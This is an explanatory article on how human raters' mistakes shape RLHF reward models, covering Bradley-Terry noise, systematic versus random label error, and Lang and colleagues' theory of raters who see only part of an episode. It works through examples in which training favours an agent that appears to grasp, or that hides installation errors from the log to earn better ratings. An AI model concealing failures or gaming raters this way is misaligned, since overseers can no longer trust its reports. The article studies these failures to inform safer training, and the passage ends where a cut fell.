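# Models of human label error in reward learning: what raters cannot see and cannot check in time

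## How a reward model learns from human labels, and where labels go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for good performance. A person, called the rater, compares two of the system's outputs and records which is better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many of these records, and it then scores outputs in the rater's place. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern method to work on learning from preferences that two groups began independently in 2011. RLHF is now a standard stage in training large language models. Some kinds of rater mistake damage the reward model far more than others.

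OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on joint work with DeepMind, gives an early example of label error. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts by eye. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the mistake as a false belief, since raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was merely in front of it, and gave credit for a grasp. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth. Collecting more labels would have been a poor substitute, because other raters watching the same video would have had the same trouble.

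### From two outputs to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop that most people now mean by RLHF. A policy, the rule by which the system being trained picks its actions, produces behaviour. Software selects pairs of short clips of that behaviour and shows them to a rater, who marks one clip as better, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. Declined pairs are dropped, and each recorded judgment is a label. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the labels, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy toward behaviour with a higher predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

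The method needs little human time. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare the average pair. In a set of simulated robotics tasks, training with about 700 labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. Each human judgment, mistaken or not, therefore affects how the model scores a great deal of behaviour that no human looked at.

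With language models, raters judge written answers to a prompt instead of clips, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the original. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that these methods still assume the same link between a rater's choices and the value of the outputs.

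That link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The literature on reward learning also calls a rater who fits it Boltzmann-rational. Write G for the return, the true total value of everything the system did in one episode. Between two courses of behaviour A and B, the rater picks A with probability

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

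β measures how consistent the rater is. When β is very large, the rater almost always picks the better of the two, and when it is near zero, the rater picks almost at random. Probabilities are often easier to work with as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of picking A to the chance of picking B. Under this formula, the log-odds equal β times the gap in return. A rater who picks A 80% of the time has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and an even split has log-odds of zero. To fit the reward model, the developers replace the returns with the model's scores and adjust them until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, and training reduces the total loss.

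### What endless comparisons would settle

Suppose that the rater sees everything, errs exactly as the formula describes with a known β, and compares every pair over and over. The share of choices for each pair then converges on the true probability. Since σ rises steadily, each probability corresponds to exactly one gap in return. These gaps give the return of every course of behaviour relative to any one chosen as the zero point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the theorem behind this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate it as the result that the choice probabilities determine the return up to an additive constant. Adding the same constant to every return does not change which policy is best. The rewards of single steps remain partly undetermined,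 but they affect the choice of policy only through the return.

The rater's mistakes let a reward model learn how far apart outputs are in value. A rater who never erred would reveal only their order. For example, given three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 and another three worth 0, 9 and 10, such a rater would rank both sets the same way. But a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, worth 5 on average, is better than a guaranteed middle outcome in the first set and worse in the second. So perfect labels can't establish which set the policy is facing. A Boltzmann-rational rater makes more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes measures how close they are.

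Skalse and colleagues warn that this knowledge depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data, and that many other kinds of noise would not provide it. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people are not Boltzmann-rational. They defend the assumption as optimistic because problems that arise even with a Boltzmann-rational rater should be at least as bad with a real one.

### Random error and systematic error

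Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of a wrong label approaches zero as the gap in value grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which is equivalent to flipping 5% of labels. This kind of error is random, meaning that its chance does not depend on any feature of the output that a model could learn to produce. Error is systematic when wrong labels recur whenever an output has some feature that a model can learn to produce. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show the difference.

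If a rater prefers the better of two outputs 80% of the time (log-odds of 1.39) and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the better output wins 74% of the time (log-odds of 1.05). It wins when the rater chose it and the label was not flipped (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or when the rater chose the worse output and the label was flipped (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The gap is smaller, but with enough labels the reward model will still score the better output higher. The same is true at any flip rate below one half, because flipping a share η of the labels multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − 2η, which is positive when η is below 0.5. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows this same range of flip rates in its model of noisy labels.

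Suppose instead that 70% of the labels on one class of outputs are flipped, such as the clips in which the hand hovers in front of the ball, and the other labels are left alone. The better output then wins 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of comparisons with that class, which is log-odds of −0.49. The order is reversed there, so a policy can raise its score by producing more of the outputs that fool the rater. If such comparisons make up a tenth of the dataset, only 7% of all labels are flipped. This dataset is more dangerous than the randomly flipped one, even though it has fewer wrong labels.

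More labels do not help with this, since they only estimate the 38% more exactly. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a paper about raters under stress, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that independent errors centred on the right answer average out, while a persistent bias in one direction survives aggregation even if every rater judges independently. They hypothesise that stress causes such a bias but have not yet tested this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the point for one bias. If raters favour answers that affirm the user's stated view, the learned reward favours agreement too. The derivation leaves out finite-sample noise, so the effect does not depend on a shortage of data.

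Statistical corrections exist for random label error, but they can make systematic error worse. Wang and colleagues derive a formula that undoes uniform flipping. If the noisy reward model puts the gap between two outputs at d, the clean gap is ln[(e^d − a) / (1 − a·e^d)], where a = η/(1 − η) and η is the flip rate. With η = 0.1, the formula correctly turns a gap of 1.05 into 1.39. But for the reversed class, it turns a gap of −0.49 into −0.62, which strengthens a wrong preference. The formula also requires η, which Wang and colleagues treat as a setting to tune because nobody can observe it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to modeling systematic error because it lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the two outputs and how they relate.

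Random error still does harm. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in a public preference dataset and used it to train reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of labels swapped, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred output dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, and it fell to chance only at 50%, much as the arithmetic predicts. The margin between the scores of preferred and rejected outputs shrank much sooner, halving by the time 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. This is a concern because Wang and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets are usually noisy. As the signal weakened, the scores also tracked answer length more closely.

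Wu then swapped 30% of labels again, this time choosing which ones. Swapping labels on the pairs with the widest margins left the signal largely intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much signal remains. These errors are not quite systematic in the sense defined above, because closeness is not a feature that a policy can learn to put into an output. Developers also cannot count on raters to catch bad labels on a second look. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers. On some trials, Wu then presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such switches.

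### Faults that a rater misses

The outputs that matter most here are subtly wrong ones, with faults that the rater can't see, doesn't have time to check for, or doesn't pay attention to. If the rater or the reward model approves such an output, the approval is a false positive. In the robot hand example, the raters could see the hand and the ball but not the distance between them, so they had to guess it. Formal models of this situation assume that the rater forms a belief about what actually happened from partial observations and chooses based on that belief.

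In other cases the rater can see the whole output but doesn't have time to check it. Three to five seconds is enough to judge a two-second clip of a walking robot but too short to find one bad step in a long proof. Lang and Forré distinguish this problem from that of the robot hand, where the rater lacks access to the full behaviour. Here the rater has access but lacks the capacity to evaluate what they see, and their example is an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Capacity includes competence as well as time, though the two are hard to separate, since someone with enough time could presumably learn the mathematics.

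Raters can also miss a fault that is visible and quick to confirm because they never look at it. Xing observes that people attend to what is easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence. Labels come out near an even split when two outputs are close in value, and also when a large difference between them is hidden. Bradley-Terry treats both cases as a small gap in value. Xing's alternative includes an attention multiplier, a number for how strongly a real difference shows up in the label.

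Unlimited time would fix only the errors raters make because they run out of time, and only if they are able to carry out the check. It would not help with the robot hand, because the clip lacks depth information however many times the rater replays it. Whether it would help with errors of attention is less clear. Extra time helps if the rater spends it on the part of the output that contains the fault, but a rater who suspects nothing has little reason to look there and may well spend the time on how well the output is written.

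### Why the mistakes need a model of their own

A learning algorithm cannot work out both a rater's values and the rater's mistakes from the labels alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for behaviour in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which holds the person's values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any values, some planner connects the two. The simplest such planner ignores the values and produces the same behaviour whatever they are. Similarly, someone who pursues a goal flawlessly will act exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards. Watching for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that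 the observer knows the behaviour perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot identify a person's values by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, then the simplest explanations include degenerate ones, such as that the person has no values and follows a fixed routine. And any sensible account of a person has a counterpart of about the same complexity with the values reversed. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. They conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions about the person's values or biases that no amount of observation could supply.

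Their setting is a person acting in an environment, not a rater choosing between outputs, but the same difficulty arises with raters. The 38%, for example, could come from a rater who wants the ball grasped and whose labels flip 70% of the time when the hand is in the way, or from a rater who mildly prefers hands in front of balls and whose labels never flip. The two raters would give identical labels but want opposite things from the robot. To choose between these explanations, somebody has to model the error by stating what the rater could see, how long the rater had and where the rater was looking.

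## Raters who see only part of what the model did

Lang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) changed one assumption of the standard theory. Their rater sees only part of what the system did, but still has fixed values and makes Boltzmann-rational choices. The model contains no haste, fatigue or confusion about values, so any failure comes from the missing information. The researchers had software assistants in mind. ChatGPT, for example, can read web pages that its user never sees, and the user can still click thumbs up or thumbs down on the answer.

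### What the rater believes

An episode is a sequence of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, including what the rater can't see. The true reward function gives each state a value, and the return G is the sum of these values over the episode. An observation function determines what the rater sees in each state, and several states may look the same to the rater. The policy has access to the full state, so it can react to things that the rater can't see.

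The rater knows that the view is incomplete and fills the gaps with a belief. Write s for a complete course of events and o for the observations that it leaves the rater with. Then B(s | o) is the probability that the rater assigns to s after seeing o. These probabilities make up the belief matrix, a table with one row for each o and one column for each s, in which every row adds up to 1. To put a value on what they saw, the rater multiplies the return of each course of events by its probability and adds the results:

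(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all s.

The formula for choices stays the same, except that these expected values take the place of the true returns:

P(o over o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))).

In the robot hand example, suppose a real grasp is worth 10, a hand hovering in front of the ball is worth 0, and the two look identical on video. A rater who thinks a real grasp is 70% likely will value the clip at 7, whichever of the two happened.

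A careful rater could form this belief by Bayes' rule, starting from a prior over the policies that might have produced the episode and from knowledge of how the environment works. The main results hold for any table of beliefs whose rows add up to 1, even if the beliefs are absurd, as long as the belief depends only on the observations and the rater uses it to compute an expected value.

The model now has two sources of error, the rater's belief and the noise in the rater's choice. Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, asked why it needs both. Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, answered that the belief determines which facts enter the comparison, while the noise, as in the standard theory, reflects how much the rater cares about those facts.

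### Why training favours good appearances

Developers who run ordinary RLHF on these labels treat them as if the rater had seen everything. They look for a score G̃ that satisfies

P(s over s′) = σ(β(G̃(s) − G̃(s′))).

Suppose that each state always produces the same observation, and write O(s) for what the rater sees of s. With endless comparisons the developers learn the exact choice probabilities. The log-odds of each choice equal β times the gap in scores on the developers' assumption, and β times the gap in the rater's expected values in fact. Setting the two equal and dividing by β gives

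G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = (B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(s′)).

Fix s′ as the zero point, and the score of every other course of events follows up to a constant:

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

The apparent return of a course of events s is the value that the rater expects after seeing only the visible part of s. A reward model that has learned the apparent return predicts the labels perfectly, but it gives the same score to any two courses of events that look alike to the rater, however much they differ in value. More labels would not correct this error, because it is systematic.

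The derivation assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. If the observation could vary, each choice probability would be an average over the possible observations. The log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds, so the last step would fail.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise the average of this score. J(π) is the average true return when policy π is running, and J_obs(π) is the average apparent return. Both are weighted sums of the same true returns. J weights each course of events by the probability that it happens, while J_obs weights it by the probability that the rater assigns to it, averaged over what the policy causes the rater to see. A policy can therefore raise J_obs either by making good outcomes more common or by making the rater believe more often that they happened, and ordinary training rewards both equally.

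### Overestimation, underestimation and two kinds of failure

To classify the results, Lang and colleagues split the rater's mistake about an episode into two quantities. The overestimation error is how far the apparent return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error is how far it falls short:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At most one of the two errors is above zero in any episode. The rater who values the ambiguous clip at 7 overestimates a hovering hand by 7 and underestimates a real grasp by 3. Averaging each error over the episodes a policy produces gives the policy's two errors, Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Raising either average misleads the rater, while lowering it informs them.

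Both kinds of failure are defined relative to a reference policy, which in the theorem is a truly optimal policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. In the interview with Filan, Emmons gives the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather go out to play, and so sweeps the dirt under the couch. The parents believe the house is cleaner than it is, and they think better of the child as a result.

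A policy shows overjustification if it has both a lower underestimation error and a lower true return J than the reference. For example, the same child might carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see the work going on. The parents then have a more accurate picture of the work, but the child keeps interrupting the television they are trying to watch. The term comes from psychology, where it means that an outside reward weakens a person's own motivation for a task. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends an entire hour-long weekly meeting with an advisor on last week's work. The advisor learns more about that week, but fifteen minutes would have been enough, and the rest of the hour could have gone to planning.

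Neither error counts as a failure by itself. In one of the paper's small examples, the policy that training selects looks better than it is but is still the best one available. In another, the rater judges four options. The best one looks the same as a disastrous one, so the rater marks both down, and training selects a mediocre option that is better than it looks. This meets the definition of overjustification, because the mediocre option is worth less than the best one and the rater underestimates it less. The policy here doesn't go out of its way to show the rater anything, as a policy does when it carries a broom past the television, but the term covers any loss of value that comes with less underestimation.

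### The theorem

Theorem 4.5 of the paper connects the two failures to training, assuming that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π* is optimal for the true return but not for the apparent return, and a policy π_obs is optimal for the apparent return but not for the true one, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that in every episode E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. If the rater overestimates, the first error equals the gap and the second is zero. If the rater underestimates, the second error equals the size of the gap, and its minus sign restores the direction. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

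Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

π_obs has a higher J_obs than π*, because π_obs maximizes J_obs and π* does not. It has a lower J, because π* maximizes J and π_obs does not. So J_obs − J is larger for π_obs, and by the equation Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger too. This requires a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

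The condition that π* is not also optimal for appearance rules out ties. If the two policies looked equally good, the definition of deceptive inflation would not apply even if π_obs misled the rater more, because the definition also requires π_obs to score higher.

The theorem mostly classifies the failures that occur when the best-looking policy is not the best one. It does not show how often that happens or how much value is lost. Its central step assumes nothing about RLHF or how the rater chooses, so it applies to any two policies where the worse one looks better. Emmons told Filan something similar, though he said he would want to check the mathematics. He described a tension between how good the world is and how good a person thinks it is, with RLHF as just one method that maximises the second. Filan added that people who picked whichever system looked best to them would run into the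 same problem.

The choice of reference matters more. Emmons said that he and his coauthors had considered a definition into which a reader could insert any reference policy, but dropped it because changing the reference can change the meaning of the result so much. The proof fails if the reference is an arbitrary policy that is worse than the trained one. Filan pointed out that using the optimal policy as the reference has an odd consequence. The optimal policy might happen to teach the rater a great deal, and a trained policy that taught less could then count as deceptive.

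### An installer that hides its errors

Appendix B of the paper has two examples small enough to solve by hand. In the first, an agent types commands into a user's terminal, and the rater reads only the log. The agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward and installing CUDA adds another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages but leaves success messages in the log. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r, which represents how much the user minds the concealment.

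If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error. Let p_hide be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The possible endings after the drivers are installed are as follows.

| What happened | What the log has on CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
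|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped | nothing | 1 | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) |
| Install failed, error logged | an error | −4 | −4 |
| Install failed, error hidden | nothing | −4 − r | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) |
| Install succeeded | a success message | 11 | 11 |

The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. An error in the log leaves the rater with a value of −4, and a silent log leaves the rater with 1 − p_hide(5 + r). Hiding the error looks better whenever the second number is larger, that is, whenever

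p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

Training switches from one command to the other at this threshold, which does not depend on p, the chance of success. With r = 1, training selects the honest command only if the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. With r = 5, the rater has to be more than 50% sure. A rater who minds concealment more needs less suspicion to deter it, but a very trusting rater can still lose a lot. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 5% will reward hiding for any r below 95.

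The agent's best choice depends on p. An attempt with normal logging returns 11p − 4(1 − p) on average, and stopping returns 1. If p is above one third, the attempt is better. The next table gives the average returns, with r = 1, for two settings that Lang and colleagues also simulated.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True, apparent (p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5) | True, apparent (p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9) |
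|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1, −2 | 1, −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5, 3.5 | −2.5, −2.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3, 4.5 | −3.4, −2.86 |

In the first setting, the honest installation has the highest true value, 3.5, but training selects the installation with hidden errors because it looks better to the rater, at 4.5. Half of its attempts fail, and each failure is worth −5 but looks like −2, so the rater overestimates its value by 1.5 on average. The rater does not overestimate the honest installation, so this is deceptive inflation. The user loses only 0.5 here because r is small.

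In the second setting, CUDA will probably not install, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves a silent log, and this rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Training therefore selects installing CUDA with normal logging, which fails nine times out of ten. The user gains only evidence that the agent did not hide a failed attempt. The average true return drops from 1 to −2.5 while the underestimation error drops from 5.4 to zero, which makes this a case of overjustification.

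A more trusting rater would not have helped, because below the threshold training selects the hidden installation in this setting too. Training never selects stopping as long as CUDA has any chance of installing, since hiding errors produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success. When the chance of success is low, no value of p_hide leads ordinary training to the right policy.

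### A log that nobody wanted

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. With default settings, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so the log looks the same whether the installation succeeded or was never attempted. The agent can instead request verbose output, which records a success in detail that the user would rather not read. A successful installation is worth 5 with default settings and 5 − r with verbose output, and a failed one is worth −1. Let p_default be the probability that the rater assigns to a successful installation with default settings when the log contains no message about NumPy.

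Skipping NumPy then appears to add 5·p_default, although it really adds nothing. Verbose installation adds p(5 − r) − (1 − p) on average, both in truth and in appearance, because the log reveals everything. Skipping looks better when

p_default > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5,

and below that threshold training selects the verbose log. With an even chance of success and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3. The quiet installation is really the best choice and adds 2, against 1.5 for the verbose one. A rater with 90% trust values skipping at 4.5, so the agent does nothing and gets the credit. A rater with 10% trust values it at 0.5, so the agent fills the log with text that the user didn't want, in order to prove that it did the work.

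The quiet installation is rated below skipping at every level of trust, because it looks exactly like skipping when it succeeds and shows the rater an error when it fails. Emmons explained to Filan why this happens in general. When observations are fixed, RLHF amounts to ranking all courses of events by the rater's estimate and picking the top one, so it never picks good work that no one can see.

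The skipping policy at 90% trust also meets both definitions, which describe changes in the rater's errors relative to the best policy. Skipping the installation raises the overestimation error from 0 to 4.5. It also lowers the underestimation error from 0.25 to 0, because the rater slightly undervalued the quiet installations that no longer take place, and it reduces true return.

Overjustification may still be the preferable failure. Filan suggested that it is a tax on caution, since the agent has to show that it did nothing wrong only because the rater has reason to suspect it. Emmons agreed that one can see it as a tax, and he regarded it as a trade-off between two things people want, being informed and having the work done well, rather than as a new danger. He even saw something hopeful in it, because the training that rewards an agent for hiding its failures also rewards it for correcting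 the rater's low opinion of work that it did well.

### How well the simulations matched

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by simulation. They gave a learning program all 28 pairs of possible episodes and the exact choice probabilities of a synthetic rater who held the stated belief. The program fitted a reward for each state by logistic regression, and a standard planning algorithm then found the best policy for those rewards. With p fixed at 0.5, they varied r and the rater's belief over a grid. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched exactly at the threshold the formula gave. In the NumPy example, it matched the formula except in four cases, where the agent chose verbose logging but the formula predicted it would skip the installation.

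One possible cause of the mismatch is that the program in the simulation had to score each course of events by adding up a reward for each state, whereas the derivation of the apparent return assumes that the learner can give any score to any whole course of events. Such a sum can reproduce the apparent returns exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example. When state rewards are added up, installing Python must be worth the same whether a visible NumPy failure or no message follows. The rater's labels break this rule, since silence after Python earns a bonus for a NumPy installation that might have happened. The fitted rewards can therefore only approximate the labels, which lowers the score of skipping and favours verbose logging, the direction of all four mismatches.

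The simulations confirm that the algebra describes what a simple learner does. They used no people or language models, and the synthetic rater was programmed to hold the assumed beliefs. Testing whether real raters err in the same way would require experiments with human raters.

### A rater who knew the policy

The problem depends on the rater's belief staying the same while the policy changes. Appendix D.2 of the paper removes this condition. If the rater knows exactly which policy produced the episode, knows how the environment works, and updates by Bayes' rule without error, then J_obs(π) = J(π) for every policy, and training on the apparent return is the same as training on the true return. This is because a correct posterior, averaged over the observations a policy produces, equals the probabilities with which the policy produces each course of events.

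The rater can still be wrong about single episodes. For example, an agent might install the drivers and then flip a coin between stopping and installing CUDA with errors hidden, with p = 0.5 and r = 1. It stops in half of all episodes and hides a failure in a quarter of them, so a rater who knows this will give a silent log a one-in-three chance of being a hidden failure and value it at −1. That value is 2 too low for each stop and 4 too high for each hidden failure, but stops are twice as common, so the errors cancel on average.

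No real rater knows the policy, meaning how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Someone who did could work out the policy's average return without watching any episodes, and would not need to compare outputs. The policy also changes during training. Filan pointed out that people give ratings before training is finished, so even a rational rater's beliefs may not match the final system.

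The rater's belief has to change with every policy tried during training, so a fixed belief matrix is not enough, even if it is right about the best policy. In the setting where CUDA rarely installs, the best policy always stops after the drivers. A rater who knew this would read every silent log as a stop and set p_hide to zero. A policy that hid its errors would then look better than stopping, and training on those labels would move the agent away from the policy that the rater had judged correctly.

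Filan described the same difficulty as a search for an equilibrium. If raters think deception is likely, the agent will justify itself and their suspicion will be misplaced, but if they think it unlikely, the agent will deceive them. Emmons said the authors had thought about this as a game in which the rater chooses a belief function in advance and training then produces the policy that looks best under it. Some beliefs would lead to better behaviour than others, but the paper does not analyse the game. In the first setting of the CUDA example, a rater who picked a p_hide of 0.9 regardless of the evidence would get the honest installer.

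### Whether a less rational rater would do better

That last case complicates the claim that assuming a rational rater is optimistic. The claim is reasonable, since real raters add errors of their own, but it does not always hold, because a rater with an inaccurate belief can, by luck or design, produce better labels than one with an accurate belief.

Lang and colleagues prove that changing how the rater chooses cannot always make up for what the rater cannot see. Their example has three options, a, b and c. Options b and c look the same to the rater, and a looks different. Option c is the best choice, although it occasionally leads to a's outcome. Whatever rule the rater uses to turn observations into choices, the reward model must give b and c the same score. If it scores their shared appearance above a, training selects b, which produces that appearance every time. If it scores a higher,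 training selects a. Training could select c only if the scores tied exactly.

Developers who knew the belief matrix could build it into training and infer the true return from the same labels, though this corrects only some of these failures. Letting raters see more is a more direct remedy. Emmons mentioned tools that would let raters find out what an agent had done on a computer or on the internet. These tools would cost money to develop and take up raters' time, and he thought one could weigh both against the gain in true return.

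Other simplifications are harder to assess. The model assumes that the rater assigns a probability to every complete course of events. People don't do this in complicated environments, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about the few features that matter for the reward. The model also assumes a single rater whose moods don't change. It leaves out what the agent tells the rater, since observations depend only on the state of the environment. It therefore doesn't cover a system that manages someone's savings and reports gains that don't exist, and so it probably understates how much an agent can mislead a rater.

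A looser reading of partial observation could extend the model to raters who see everything but can't work it all out. Emmons gave Filan the example of chess against a machine that searches ten times as many positions as the human. One can treat the value of a position the human never reached as a hidden variable that only the machine can see. This was part of his motivation for the model, but he was clear that the paper proves nothing precise about it, so the results apply only by analogy to raters who are short of time or computing power.

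### Deception without intent

Lang and colleagues base their notion of deception on a philosophical definition by Park and colleagues, who describe it as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. In the model, the rise in overestimation represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents the pursuit of something else. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out intention, which a separate line of research includes in the definition, so calling an agent "deceptive" here makes no claim about what goes on inside it. An agent that happened to add `2>/dev/null` during training, and received better labels because the errors disappeared from the log, would meet the definition even if it had no representation of the rater or the rater's beliefs.

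Whether a policy meets the definition can therefore depend on whether the rater draws a foolish conclusion. Emmons imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door and a person who concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best when it is applied to the outcome of an optimisation process. Training would not generally favour opening the door, but if doing so reliably earned better ratings, training would reinforce it, and the robot would keep opening doors because people were wrong about what it meant.

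The definition can also cover a policy that has done nothing wrong and hides only bad luck. In another of the paper's examples, chance decides where an episode begins. A detour would earn some extra reward, but it would also reveal to the rater that the episode had a bad start. For some reward values, training selects the policy that skips the detour, because the rater then can't tell the bad start from a better one.

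The same failures carry over to methods that have no separate reward model. Lang and colleagues base this claim on a result by Hejna and Sadigh about inverse preference learning, a family of methods that includes direct preference optimisation. These methods converge on a policy that maximises the implicit reward that best matches the rater's choices. If the rater chooses from partial observations, the implicit return is again G_obs, and the theorem applies as before. The claim depends on that convergence result, because the paper's simulations cover only training with an explicit reward model. But on this argument the problem comes from the labels, so a developer who removes the reward model and keeps the same raters with the same view of the log should expect the same incentives.

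## Whether a correct model of the rater's beliefs repairs the labels

Developers who knew the rater's beliefs could treat each label as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened, rather than of what did happen, as ordinary training does. In the robot hand example, a rater who approves of a clip because the hand seems to hold the ball has shown that grasping is good, even though the robot grasped nothing. Lang and Forré propose attributing the approval to the grasp the rater believed in, then training the robot to perform it. Lang and colleagues had already worked out how much developers could learn this way if they knew the belief matrix B exactly and had unlimited comparisons.

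### What the labels leave open

When developers build B into training, the reward model still scores whole courses of events, but the developers now average those scores, weighted by the rater's beliefs, before they compare two observations. They adjust the scores until the differences between the averages predict the labels. With unlimited data, this produces a return that predicts every choice probability correctly. The true return G does so, but other returns may too. Theorem 5.2 of the paper describes the full set of such returns.

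Let G̃ be another return that predicts the same probabilities as G. Each probability corresponds to exactly one gap in expected value, so B·G̃ and B·G can differ only by a constant c. Every row of B sums to 1, so averaging leaves c unchanged. Therefore G′ = G̃ − G − c averages to zero under every belief the rater forms, or B·G′ = 0. The set of all such G′ is the kernel of B, written ker B.

A return must also be a sum of rewards for single states. Write Γ for the operation that adds up these rewards along each course of events, and im Γ, the image of Γ, for all the returns that it can produce. The returns that fit the labels are then exactly

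G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in both ker B and im Γ.

Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the labels determine the return up to a constant, as they do for a rater who sees everything. Otherwise, several returns fit the labels equally well and may have different optimal policies, and more labels from the same rater can't rule any of them out.

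The CUDA example contains a simple case with two outcomes. The agent can install CUDA successfully with normal logging or with error messages switched off, and the log shows the same success message either way. Both outcomes are really worth 11. Suppose that a rater who reads the message thinks normal logging 80% likely. If x is the value of success with normal logging and y is the value of success with errors switched off, the labels reveal only that

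0.8x + 0.2y = 11.

The true values fit this equation, but so do x = 10.75 and y = 12. With an even chance of success and a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, these false values make normal logging worth 3.375 on average and hiding errors worth 3.5. Training would then select the agent that hides its errors, even though the developers modeled the rater's beliefs correctly. Every comparison that involves this log depends on the same average, so none can determine x and y separately. Much larger distortions fit just as well, since y can be arbitrarily high if x is low enough.

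If each course of events produces a fixed observation and two of them look alike, B has more columns than rows, so its kernel contains nonzero vectors. Only the requirement that returns be sums of state rewards can then remove the ambiguity. It does so in the NumPy example, where a silent log may mean a quiet success or no attempt, because other logs in that example are unambiguous. If the agent tries to install NumPy before Python, it fails visibly, and comparing this with doing nothing shows how much a failure lowers the return. Adding that amount back to the return for a failure that follows a successful Python installation gives the value of Python alone. This is what the silent log is worth if there was no attempt, so the developers can solve for the value of a quiet success. A rater who thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of being a quiet success values it at 4.5 more than Python alone,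 so the true value of a quiet success is 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

Noisy observations can do less damage than missing ones. Lang and colleagues prove that the labels determine the return if the rater sees noisy versions of the states and is a Bayesian who gives every sequence of states some probability. The proof also requires that each sequence produce a different distribution of observations.

### Four test cases

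Lang and colleagues tried the corrected training in four settings of the installation examples where ordinary training goes wrong. The rater was again synthetic, and the penalty r was 1.

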